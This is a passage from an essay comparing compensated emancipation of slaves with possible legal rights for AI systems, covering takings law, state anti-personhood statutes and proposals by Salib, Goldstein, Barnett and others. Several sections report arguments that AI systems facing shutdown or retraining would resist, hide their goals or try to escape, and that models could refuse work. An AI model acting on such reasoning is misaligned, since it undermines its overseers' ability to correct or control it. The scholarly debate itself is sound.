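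Four days later, Sherman issued Special Field Order No. 15. It set aside about 400,000 acres of confiscated land along the coasts of South Carolina, Georgia and northern Florida for freed families, who could rent it and eventually buy it. At forty acres each, the size in the phrase "forty acres and a mule", the land was enough for about 10,000 families. Even if the order had lasted, most of the nearly four million people freed by the war would have received no land.

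Andrew Johnson, who became president in April 1865, at first talked of confiscating large estates. But he soon pardoned many former Confederates, and the pardons generally restored their property, except for slaves. Most of the families who had settled on the land Sherman set aside lost it to the former owners. By 1866 land reform had little chance.

Hershkoff and Smith (2023) argue that Johnson used pardons to obstruct the distribution of land, and that the Supreme Court helped restore the planters' power. They focus on *United States v. Klein*, decided in the same term as *Osborn*, in which the Court allowed a pardoned owner's estate to recover money for cotton the government had seized. Former rebels could thus regain land and the value of their cotton, while section 4 barred payment for slaves even to owners who had always been loyal.

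A few freed people received federal money on other grounds. Black soldiers could collect enlistment bounties, and some former slaves applied to the Southern Claims Commission. *Slavery, Freedom, and Social Claims to Property among African Americans* (Penningroth 1997) describes the claim of Pompey Bacon, a seventy-year-old farmer in Liberty County, Georgia. In 1873 he sought payment for property he had owned while enslaved, which Union soldiers had taken during a raid. His brother and other freed people came to testify for him. The law of slavery had treated such belongings as the master's, so by hearing the claim the commission gave Bacon a standing that François had lacked in Louisiana. But it could pay him only for goods the army had taken, not for his years of unpaid work.

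Without land of their own, most freed people had to work for those who had it. They refused to work in gangs under an overseer again, and many withheld their labour until planters offered better terms. The result was usually sharecropping, in which a family farmed a plot and gave the landowner part of the crop. Ager and colleagues note that planters had to offer freed people more than they had spent on keeping slaves, because workers could now leave. Freed people therefore gained income and control over their work, but little property to pass on.

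Collins, Holtkamp and Wanamaker (2022) note in *Black Americans' Landholdings and Economic Mobility after Emancipation* that many people see the failure to give freed people land or compensation as a cornerstone of racial inequality. Bunk reports that by 1880 more than 90 per cent of freed people's sons still lived in the South, and most were farm labourers, tenants or sharecroppers.

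## What AI developers own and what AI rights would take from them

AI systems are currently property under the law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that wherever the law has classified AI systems, it has treated them as objects rather than as subjects with rights and duties. If a legislature gave them rights, it might take something from the companies that own them. Those companies could then argue, as opponents of uncompensated abolition did in the 1860s, that the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for what it takes. They could make the same argument against a state, because the Supreme Court has held states to the same duty since 1897.

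An AI system could become a legal person, able to hold rights and duties in law, and still be owned. Alexander and colleagues distinguish fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates, from natural persons, such as human beings, whom the law merely recognises. A company is a legal person, yet its shareholders own it. A legislature could give an AI system a similar status, perhaps so that injured people could sue it, and leave the developer in control. But international law and the laws of most states protect natural persons from slavery, so recognising an AI system as a natural person would presumably end the developer's title to it.

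### State laws against AI personhood

No court has granted AI legal personhood (Kalantry, 2025, *Legal Personhood of Potential People*), and some American states have passed laws to prevent it. Idaho was the first, in 2022. Its statute provides that artificial intelligence, "environmental elements", nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" (Justia, 2023, *Personhood Status*). It does not change the legal status of companies or municipalities. The Idaho Freedom Foundation, an advocacy group, supported an earlier version of the bill, saying it would protect property rights, including "the right to own and control animals, natural resources, and technology".

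The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which took effect on 1 May 2024, forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence. It also covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has sued to overturn the law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

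North Dakota and Tennessee used a milder method. In 2023 North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from the general definition of "person" in its code. Liebman (2026) points out in *Legislating Nonpersonhood* that the exclusion only guides how other statutes are read and does not forbid anyone to grant AI personhood. Tennessee adopted a similar definition in April 2026 that, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, also excludes algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine".

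Other bills have stalled. Oklahoma's House passed one 94 to 2 in March 2026, and it had cleared a committee by late April. It does not seem to have become law. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation.

Ohio's House Bill 469 goes further than any of the enacted laws. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, leading a business or bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, the bill's sponsor answered "imago dei", meaning that humans bear God's image. In April 2026 the bill was still before the House Technology and Innovation Committee. In November, Ford (2026) reported in *Ohio AI regulations likely to stall as lawmakers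 approach December deadline* that eight AI bills were in that committee and that the state was unlikely to pass major AI rules before the end of the year. Bills that have not passed by then lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends.

The Regulatory Review criticises these laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for revisiting them as the science develops. But they are ordinary statutes, so a later legislature could repeal any of them, and Congress could override them.

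### What a developer holds

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Running it also takes software and many specialised chips. A developer's legal claim to some of these assets is much stronger than to others.

Chips are ordinary physical property, and many developers rent them from other companies. Because chips can run any model, they would keep most of their value if one model gained the right to leave.

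Copyright protects the software that a developer's engineers write. It may not protect the weights, because an automated process sets them and American copyright law requires a human author. Liebman cites a 2025 appeals court decision, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, which held that an AI system cannot be the "author" of what it creates. The case concerned a picture, and the court did not consider weights.

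Trade secret law probably gives a developer its best claim to weights. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights kept on a company's guarded servers fit this definition well. A company that publishes its weights gives up the secret and has to rely on whatever copyright and licence terms it can enforce.

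The developer's income comes from contracts with customers, who usually pay for access to a model without receiving a copy. These contracts are worth little unless the developer can make the model work on demand.

Investors depend on these assets indirectly. Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's business after a restructuring in October 2025, but shareholders own part of a company, not its models. If the government took a model, the claim for compensation would normally belong to the company.

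Lenders are in much the same position as the mortgagees of the 1830s, though their collateral is usually safer. In 2023 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, borrowed $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips. If the models running on those chips gained rights, the lenders would still have the chips as collateral, but they could lose money if AI companies could no longer pay to rent the computing power.

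A lender with a claim on the weights themselves might be able to seek payment directly. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on unfinished navy boats, which gave them a right to be paid out of the boats' value. When the government took the boats, the liens became worthless, and the Supreme Court held that the government owed the suppliers compensation.

### When a law becomes a taking

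American courts are strictest about physical seizure. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a permanent physical occupation of property is a taking, however little space it uses. New York had required a landlord to let a cable company fix its equipment to her building. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) applied the same rule to movable goods. The government had demanded part of raisin growers' crops, 47 per cent in one year, to keep prices up, and the Court held that it had to pay for the raisins.

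A regulation can also count as a taking if it destroys all of a property's economic value. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots in South Carolina, and the state then prohibited him from building on them. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Court said that the state owed compensation unless its existing property or nuisance law already prohibited what he wanted to build. But the Court limited this rule to land. It said that owners of goods should expect that new regulation of commerce might make their goods worthless. Because model weights are not land, an AI developer might not be able to rely on *Lucas*.

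Courts decide most other cases using the test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower on top of it. The Court weighed the economic impact on the owner, the interference with "investment-backed expectations" and the character of the government's action, and ruled for the city. Owners usually lose under this test, and courts have accepted very large losses in value. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), Los Angeles had banned brickmaking in a district where a man owned a brickyard worth $800,000. He said the land was worth $60,000 for other uses, and he received no compensation.

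These rules cover trade secrets as well as physical things. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency data about its pesticides, and the agency could disclose the data to the public and use them to judge competitors' applications. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the data were property under the Fifth Amendment because Missouri law protected them as trade secrets. A trade secret's value comes from keeping it from others, so disclosing it could be a taking.

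Monsanto's claim was valid only for data it had submitted between 1972 and 1978, when a federal statute guaranteed confidentiality. It had no such guarantee before 1972, and after 1978 companies had notice under the law of how the agency would use their data. Monsanto submitted more anyway to sell its products. The case therefore supports developers' claims that their secrets are property, but a government can use it to defend itself if it gave fair warning.

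### A ban on deleting models

If Congress prohibited companies from deleting the weights of publicly released models, a developer could still use its model, sell access to it or shut it down. It would only have to keep the file. Storing a two-terabyte file would cost about $550 a year at $23 per terabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage.

Such a law would probably not require payment. It resembles the landmark rules in *Penn Central*, which stop owners from demolishing historic buildings. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court also upheld a ban on selling eagle feathers that people already owned, reasoning that owners have not lost their property when they lose only one of their many rights in it.

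The developer's best reply would be that the law forces it to house an occupant permanently. In *Yee v. Escondido* (1992), the Court upheld rent control in mobile-home parks because the landlords had chosen to take tenants, but it said that a law stopping a landlord from ever ending a tenancy would be a different case. The developer's argument would be weak if the weights were simply its own file. It would be stronger if the law also declared the model a person, because the company would then be storing somebody else on its servers. It would be much stronger if the developer also had to keep the model running, because that would use its chips and electricity.

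### A right to refuse work

If a model could decline any task and its developer could not retrain it to comply, the developer would still keep the weights, the chips and the trade secret. A court would probably apply *Penn Central*, and the result would depend heavily on how often the model refused.

If a model that brings in $10 billion a year declined 3 per cent of its work, the developer would lose about $300 million a year. That loss is small by the standard of *Hadacheck*, and the government would probably not have to pay. If the model refused all work, the weights would earn nothing and the developer might win compensation, although *Lucas* suggests that even the total loss of a commercial asset other than land need not be a taking. The government could point out that safety rules and limits on working hours have cost employers a great deal without compensation, but a developer could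 answer that those employers never owned the workers.

The company could also argue that a model that would not work was occupying its machines. *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) concerned a California rule that let union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The Court treated this as a physical taking because it removed the growers' right to keep people out. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by letting the company pause the model and use the chips for something else.

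Customers who lost services would probably have no claim against the government. During the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's whole output, and a buyer with a contract at a favourable price received no steel. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract. The customers would have to seek compensation from the developer, whose contract might excuse it from paying.

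### Self-ownership with wages

A law that made each model its own owner, free to leave and to charge for its work, would be the most likely of the three to require payment. The developer would lose its title to the weights and its power to exclude others from them. If the model moved to a competitor's servers, the developer could lose its trade secret too. These losses are close to those caused by the seizure in *Horne* and the disclosure in *Monsanto*. The government would gain nothing for itself, but this would not defeat the claim, because courts measure compensation by what the owner has lost.

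The developer would lose less than the model's wages. Suppose a running model earns $3 an hour and uses $2 of computing. Before the law takes effect, the developer keeps the remaining $1. Afterwards, the model collects the $3 but must rent chips, possibly from its former owner. The developer loses $1 an hour, and a court would have to estimate how long that income would have lasted before a newer model replaced this one.

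The government could still contest the claim by arguing that a being with a mind of its own could never be property, so the law took nothing. Abolitionists had argued the same about slaves. *Lucas* allows for this argument because, under it, the government owes no compensation where existing law already limited the owner's title. But a court might find the argument odd coming from a legislature that had allowed companies to buy, sell and license models for years.

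Expectations would probably matter more. A developer could cite the laws of Utah or Tennessee as grounds for believing its title was safe, and the government could respond that public debate had already put that title in doubt. The Regulatory Review describes a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 per cent that AI systems would have some form of "inner experience" within a decade. A company that invested billions after reading such figures took a foreseeable risk.

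Congress could strengthen its position by announcing that models trained after a certain date might later gain rights. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that trained a model after that date would have had fair warning. But in *Horne* the Court refused to extend that rule to raisins, because selling an ordinary foodstuff is not a special benefit that the government may grant on condition that the seller gives up property. It is unclear whether a court would treat selling a powerful AI model as such a benefit, as the Court treated selling pesticides in *Monsanto*, or as ordinary commerce.

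### The Thirteenth Amendment and the orcas

Advocates for an AI system might try to avoid the question of payment by asking a court to free the system under the Thirteenth Amendment. The amendment provides that neither slavery nor involuntary servitude "shall exist within the United States", and does not mention persons.

The animal-rights group PETA relied on this wording in 2011, when it sued SeaWorld in the names of five captive orcas. It argued that the amendment banned a condition, regardless of who suffered it, and that courts had extended other constitutional rights to people the drafters never had in mind. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in *Tilikum v. Sea World* (2012). He concluded from the historical and present use of "slavery" and "involuntary servitude" that they were "uniquely human activities". He reasoned that broad guarantees such as due process could expand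 over time, but that the Thirteenth Amendment had a single purpose. He held that the orcas were not persons under the amendment and could not sue.

The judge's main reason, that the amendment concerns the enslavement of human beings, applies equally to software, and most courts would probably follow it, although one trial judge's decision does not bind them. The comparison between orcas and AI is also imperfect. The lawmakers of 1865 knew that Americans owned and worked horses and plainly did not mean to free them, but they had no view about thinking machines.

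Attempts to free animals through habeas corpus, the writ that freed James Somerset, have also failed. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, describes a New York case in which lawyers sought the release of two chimpanzees, Kiko and Tommy. The lawyers offered evidence that chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors, plan ahead and punish those who break group norms. An appeals court ruled that these abilities did not enable a chimpanzee to bear legal duties. An advanced AI system might meet that test better, since it could understand and perform a contract. Ehrett nevertheless thinks courts should treat AI as a tool. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, has asked whether a court could tell an AI system that it was "effectively chattel" if the system convincingly said it was unhappy.

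If a court accepted that AI systems were slaves, developers would face a further problem because section 4 of the Fourteenth Amendment bars payment for freed slaves. A company seeking payment would have to argue that it had never held a slave, and the government that freed the system would have a reason to argue the opposite. A court that followed *Tilikum* would probably limit section 4 to human beings too, which would leave the company's takings claim intact.

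### Whether makers own what they make

Developers have a moral argument that slaveholders lacked, because they made what they claim. Lawrence Solum, a law professor, examined this argument in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). It draws on John Locke's view that people own their labour and so acquire a right to what they produce with it. On this view, an AI system would belong to its maker even if it had every quality that normally makes someone a person.

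The reply is that making something is not enough to own it, since parents make children and do not own them. Making a model can therefore establish ownership only if the model is not a person, which is the point in dispute.

Someone could object that parents do not design their children. Locke made a similar point when he denied that fathers have absolute power over their sons. He argued that God is a child's maker and that a father cannot claim to be, because he does not know how the child's body is put together. An engineer who planned every part of a machine would pass this test, but the engineers who train AI models might not, because they choose the data and the method while an automated process sets the weights. As Ehrett observes, they often cannot explain why the resulting model behaves as it does.

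Deliberate design does not seem to matter to ownership anyway. If a laboratory chose every gene of a human embryo, few people would think the laboratory owned the child.

The law of slavery never followed the maker's argument, since it gave an enslaved woman's child to her owner and not to her.

Making a model may justify a narrower claim. A developer has spent its investors' money on work that the law allowed and often encouraged, so it may deserve to recover some of that money if the law changes. John Stuart Mill gave this reason for compensating slaveholders. It supports a claim against the state, but it does not show that the model owes its developer anything, just as paying for a child's upbringing does not put the child in debt to its parents.

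### Copies

The British and Washington settlements required counting the people freed. An AI model's weights can be copied exactly, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. A law freeing AI systems would have to specify whether it freed the stored weights, each running copy or each version that a customer had adapted.

Paying developers for each copy of a model would be easy to abuse. Suppose a model is worth $1 billion and runs as 100,000 copies, and a legislature therefore offers $10,000 per copy. If the developer starts another 900,000 copies before the count, it can claim $10 billion for the same asset. A cut-off date like the one in Washington's Act would not stop a company from making copies while the bill was under debate. A fixed total like Britain's £20 million would protect taxpayers, but the company with the most copies would get the largest share. Valuing each model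 once, as a business, would make more sense.

Copying also changes what an owner loses. When an enslaved person left a plantation, the planter lost that person's labour. A developer that released one copy of a model would keep the weights and could still sell access to them, but it would lose exclusive control. That could destroy most of the model's value if the free copy worked for a competitor at a lower price, though the developer might lose almost nothing if the copy did no commercial work. But the copies the developer kept would be identical to the released one and would have just as good a claim to freedom.

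The danger to the public comes from the number of AIs that could be created. Liebman imagines a programmer who creates billions of sentient beings with a few keystrokes. He writes that it would be a moral atrocity if they lived in servitude and suffering. But if they received political rights while companies or governments controlled them, they could swing elections and drain resources. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed a moratorium on research that could produce such beings, to avoid this dilemma.

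Even the cost of the ban on deletion depends on what the law counts as one model. If the law protected only the weights, a developer could shut down every running copy as long as it kept one file, which would cost a few hundred dollars a year to store. If the law protected each running copy, the developer would have to supply chips and electricity to all of them indefinitely, and a court would be much more likely to order the government to compensate the developer.

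## Proposals for AI rights and payment to developers

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (*Virginia Law Review*, 2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving advanced AI systems private law rights, meaning the rights to own property, make enforceable contracts and sue for wrongs. Developers could then no longer delete their systems at will or take whatever the systems earned. Salib and Goldstein defend the change mainly as a way to protect humans, so their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

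### Private law rights and the risk of conflict

Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI system that is about as capable as a person and has goals that only partly match its developer's. If the system's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent, it is worth much less to the developer than a system with 80 per cent overlap, so the developer will want to shut it down or retrain it. Either would prevent the system from achieving its goals, which gives it a reason to resist. Its resistance would lead people to use more force against it.

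They model this conflict as a prisoner's dilemma with invented payoffs. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks a peaceful opponent, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with less than if they had kept the peace.

In their view, a law against deleting AI systems would not solve the problem, because it would burden humans and the systems would expect humans to repeal it. An agreement not to attack would also fail, since nobody could enforce it after a war. "If all the judges are dead, what court are you going to go to?" Salib asked in an interview with Filan (2025) on episode 44 of the podcast AXRP.

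Courts can enforce smaller bargains. For example, a company might give an AI system computing time in return for a vaccine design, and either side could sue if the other broke the deal. In the model, each side gains 3 from every such trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, and both can keep trading.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and write that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That is true only if the discount is small. At 3 per trade, the total never reaches 5,000 if each side discounts the future by more than about 0.06 per cent between trades. Cooperation can last at discount rates of up to about 24 per cent a year if they trade daily, but only up to about 0.7 per cent if they trade monthly. The argument therefore holds only if trade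 is frequent or valuable, which it might well be.

Humans must also have something to sell. An AI system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers, even if it could do the job better, because people do not need AI chips to live. A system short of electricity would be more dangerous, since humans would be using the resource it needed most.

Even when trade would give both sides the best outcome, humans and AI systems would each do better to attack if they expected the other to. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting rights early, before AI systems are dangerous, because making this sacrifice would signal that humans intend to cooperate. They acknowledge that contracts would require humans to share what a weak system produced, when they could otherwise keep all of it.

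Developers would bear most of that cost, while everyone would benefit from the added safety, which is an argument for compensating developers with public money. But the danger would come from their own products, and governments do not normally pay manufacturers to make their products safe.

### Self-ownership and secure property

Matthew Barnett argues along similar lines in the online essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects AI agents with their own goals to appear before any of them could take over the world. He argues that if humans can modify or shut down these agents at any time, the agents will have reason to hide their goals or try to escape. Barnett would let them own themselves, make contracts and hold property, so that they could pursue most of their goals openly. He would also keep some of the monitoring and control that AI safety researchers recommend.

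A commenter on the essay objected that giving AI systems property rights only moves the line between what is legal and what is not. A system that could own property might still look for ways round a ban on making pathogens, just as it might have tried to get round a ban on owning property. Barnett replied that even a system that cared only about making paperclips would usually get more of them by trading than by stealing and risking deactivation. The commenter was not persuaded, and argued that a system might accept a 40 per cent chance of being caught if secretly causing a pandemic would double its wealth.

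Both points seem right. Self-ownership would remove one strong motive for deception, the fear of deletion or retraining, but it would not reduce the need to police serious crimes.

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a different argument for AI property in *48*, another episode of AXRP (Filan, 2026). He thinks that AI systems with wages and savings would want property to be secure for everyone, including humans who no longer did useful work. In his view, an older system would expect newer ones to make it obsolete one day, so it would not want a rule that let the productive seize the savings of the unproductive. Filan, the interviewer, doubted that systems doing useful work would think they had much in common with idle humans.

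Under Assadi's proposal, people could not own AI systems but could own the companies that make them, along with land, data businesses and chips. He compares this to the end of slavery, when slaveholders lost their slaves but kept their other property.

If Assadi is right that seizing one group's property makes others fear for theirs, a government that took models from developers without payment would weaken the norm he relies on. This danger seems limited, since other kinds of property remained secure in the United States after it abolished slavery without compensation in 1865.

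*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computing resources they need to exist, and that nobody should be able to take either away. This would probably make compensation much more expensive, because the government might also have to pay the owners of the chips. If a system could not give up its weights even voluntarily, it could not pledge them as security for a loan to buy its own freedom.

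### Unfree labour and the earnings share

Salib and Goldstein make an economic case for AI rights in Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a short version of a longer paper. They describe an economy as a system of unfree labour if its AI workers cannot keep their earnings, refuse a task or change employers. They argue that such systems often enrich owners while making everyone else poorer.

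They give four reasons. Workers who keep nothing they earn have little reason to work hard, and little reason to invent anything. Owners also keep them out of jobs where they would be more useful. OpenAI, for example, presumably wouldn't let its best model work at Anthropic, even if the model could do more valuable research there. It is also hard to hold workers legally accountable if they have no property to lose and cannot make binding promises.

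Salib and Goldstein cite historical evidence from the economists Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who estimate that abolishing serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 per cent and the country's total output by nearly 18 per cent. Salib and Goldstein also report that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. This comparison is weaker, because East German workers earned wages and nobody owned them. The gap could reflect central planning and old equipment as much as a lack of freedom.

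Even the Russian evidence may not apply well to AI. Serfs had families and interests of their own, and no landlord could train them to enjoy working for him. If a developer could train a model to work hard without pay, the argument about effort would largely fail. Salib and Goldstein answer that nobody knows how to do this reliably, and that current systems sometimes hide their abilities. Their argument about misallocated labour is stronger, because an owner could keep even a perfectly obedient model from a competitor that needed it more.

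They accept that rights would transfer resources from humans to AI systems. In their example, AI systems end up consuming half of everything, so humans come out ahead only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would have been without AI rights. A one-time gain of 18 per cent, like the one they report for Russia, would fall far short. But if rights raised annual growth from 3 to 4 per cent, humans would break even after about seventy-two years.

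One objection is that companies will not pay to create AI systems they cannot own. Salib and Goldstein reply that AI labs "can still be compensated for their innovations", possibly with a share of their systems' earnings. The Windfall Trust essay does not specify how large the share would be, how long it would last or whether it would be capped.

Salib and Goldstein propose the earnings share as a reward for invention, not as compensation for lost property, so the comparison with compensated emancipation is an inference. Under an earnings share, as under self-purchase or British apprenticeship, the freed party works to pay off a debt to its former owner that it never agreed to. But a developer would have spent money to create the system, and would know the terms beforehand if the law set them early enough.

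### Proposals that keep developers in control

In *Ethically Enslaving AI* (2025), Izak Tait argues that human societies may not be ready to give conscious AI systems civil rights, and that for a transitional period the systems should remain property with legal protection for their welfare.

Tait's scheme has five tiers. Regulators would measure a system's consciousness, self-awareness and agency, and the lowest of the three results would determine its tier.

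Systems in the third tier would have protections like those in animal welfare law. Systems in the fourth would still be property, but under stricter rules on oversight and liability. They would gain civil rights only in the fifth tier, and these would not include the right to vote or reproduce. Tait calls the arrangement slavery partly because he expects the word's history to create pressure for better treatment. This may be optimistic, since slavery lasted for centuries under that name.

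A developer would keep a system's labour until the system reached the fifth tier, much as an owner kept a child's labour under a free-womb law. But a child's service ended at a fixed age, while a system's would end depending on test results that its owner could influence. Because the lowest result decides the tier, a company could keep a system as property by suppressing a single trait, perhaps by training it to have no stable sense of itself. Tait calls for dedicated regulators and repeatable tests, which would make this harder.

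In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), Karsten Brensing suggests having AI systems act through their own companies. Each company could own property and be sued, but a holding company controlled by humans would own it, and people could reverse the arrangement if it went badly. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the European Union is under development.

A developer that controlled the holding company would lose little and have a weak claim to payment, but the AI system would gain little independence. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to rely on their contracts, which would be hard if their owners could take back the proceeds.

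### Objections to the comparison with slavery

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, opposes granting AI systems legal personhood now. In *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), he calls the analogy between emancipation and the legal recognition of machines "powerful but perilous". He thinks equating AI with oppressed humans could trivialise the moral achievement of human rights and overlooks the difference between having feelings and simulating them. He also warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the temptation to see a moral agent in any machine that behaves socially.

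In 2010 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued that robots should be slaves. *Ethically Enslaving AI* quotes her as saying that humanising them "dehumanises real people". She feared that people would give machines moral concern that they owed to one another.

These objections are strong against anyone who claims that today's AI systems suffer as enslaved people did. Enslaved people were plainly human, and they petitioned, rebelled and bought their relatives' freedom under laws that treated them as property. The evidence that any AI system has feelings is much weaker than the evidence that enslaved people did.

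Comparing slaveholders with AI developers is easier to defend, because it does not assume that a model resembles an enslaved person. It concerns only how governments treated people who had invested in a kind of property that the law then abolished. But even this comparison can mislead, because setting a slaveholder's loss beside a technology company's can make slavery look like a failed investment.

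Salib and Goldstein's safety argument depends on how AI systems behave, not on whether they feel anything, so Chesterman's point about simulated feelings does not rebut it. His objection about accountability is stronger. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay for any harm it caused, but the car could not pay if it owned nothing. Chesterman would rather strengthen existing liability rules and require companies to set aside money for possible harm.

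Salib and Goldstein think AI systems with property could pay damages and fines. But a newly freed system would have no savings, and paying the developer a share of its earnings would reduce what it could save. The developer could collect its share of the income from risky work and leave injured people to pursue a system that could not pay them. A legislature could limit this problem by making the developer liable for at least as much as it had received.

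Chesterman writes that most legal systems could grant AI some form of personhood today, but that none has to and none should. He accepts that AI far more intelligent than humans might one day force the law to change.

### Three settlements for one model

The form of payment matters a great deal, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion creating a model. The model earns $4 billion a year after computing costs for four years, until newer models replace it. One year after its release, a law gives the model ownership of itself. The developer has collected $4 billion, and the model's expected remaining earnings are $12 billion.

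In a public buyout, the government pays the developer $12 billion for its lost earnings. Under a capped earnings share, the model pays the developer half of its earnings after computing costs until the payments reach $5 billion. The table compares these settlements with no payment, in billions of dollars, ignoring interest and tax.

| Settlement | Taxpayers pay | Model pays | Model keeps | Developer's overall result |
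|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change in the law | 0 | 12 | 0 | +8 |
| Public buyout | 12 | 0 | 12 | +8 |
| Capped earnings share | 0 | 5 | 7 | +1 |
| No payment | 0 | 0 | 12 | −4 |

The buyout leaves the developer exactly as well off as if the law had never changed. If taxpayers instead paid 44 per cent of the model's value, the rate at which Britain paid slaveholders in money, the developer would receive about $5.3 billion, for an overall profit of $1.3 billion. That is close to its profit under the capped share, but taxpayers, rather than the model, would bear the cost.

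The settlements also differ in who bears the loss if the forecast is wrong. Suppose many freed models compete for the same work, and this one earns only $1 billion a year after computing costs. Under the earnings share, the developer receives half of that for three years, or $1.5 billion, and loses $2.5 billion overall. Under the buyout, taxpayers have already paid $12 billion for a model that will earn $3 billion.

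A cap that looks generous for one successful model can also be too low for a company that has to pay for failed ones. Suppose the developer spent another $8 billion on a second model that earned nothing. Without the law, the successful model's $16 billion would have just covered the cost of both, but with the capped share the developer receives $9 billion in all and loses $7 billion.

Even without a settlement, a developer might get some of the money back. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett suggests that AI systems aligned with particular humans could donate their income to them, so freeing these systems would cost little. A developer could therefore train a model to want to give it money. If the model handed over half of its $12 billion, the developer would make a $2 billion profit without any compensation. A legislature would have to decide whether to treat this as a voluntary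 gift or as a way of keeping the model's wages.

Assadi told Filan that companies would have more commercial reason to align AI systems if those systems could demand wages, which he sees as an advantage. But a model that wants to enrich its developer is not necessarily safe for everyone else.

### Payment announced in advance

If a company expected a full buyout for another model of the same kind, it would expect the $8 billion profit shown in the table and keep building. Taxpayers would owe $12 billion for each new model, or $120 billion for ten, and the company would have no reason to take that cost into account.

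A promise to refund costs could be worse, because it would reward companies for building models that would otherwise lose money. Suppose the government promised to pay developers their costs plus 10 per cent. A model that cost $8 billion and could earn only $5 billion over four years would normally lose $3 billion. Under the promise, the developer would collect $1.25 billion in the first year and then $8.8 billion from the government, for a profit of about $2 billion.

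Paying market value would avoid that result only if the price did not already include the promised payment. Once a government announced a buyout, investors would pay more for models they expected it to buy, so appraisers would have to estimate what each model would have earned without the promise.

An earnings share gives a legislature more control over how many such systems companies create. In the example, the developer would break even with an uncapped one-third share, or $4 billion of the model's remaining $12 billion. Goldin saw the same break-even rule in New York's and New Jersey's service ages. A larger share would encourage companies to build more systems, and a smaller one would discourage them.

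If the government announced that it would pay nothing, the company would expect to lose $4 billion on the next model and would probably not build it. Some people would welcome this, especially if they doubted that anyone should create beings with a claim to freedom. But the company might also look for ways around the law. Barnett recommends considering freedom for AI systems that demand or require it. A developer that expected no compensation would then have a reason to train its models never to ask for freedom.

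The mere possibility of a law freeing AIs without compensating their developers would deter companies much less than a firm announcement of one. If the company thought there was a one-in-four chance of such a law, it would still expect an average profit of $5 billion. It would stop building only if it put the chance above two in three.

A government could compensate developers for models already in use on the day it announced the policy, and offer only a share of earnings, or nothing, for later ones. A cut-off after the announcement would encourage companies to rush out models to qualify for payment. The District of Columbia's emancipation Act left less room for this, because its cut-off was the day it passed.

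All these effects depend on whether developers believe the government. A company that knew that the federal government had broken its promise to Maryland's loyal slaveholders might prefer a contractual share of earnings, which it could enforce in court, to a buyout that depended on a future Congress voting the funds.
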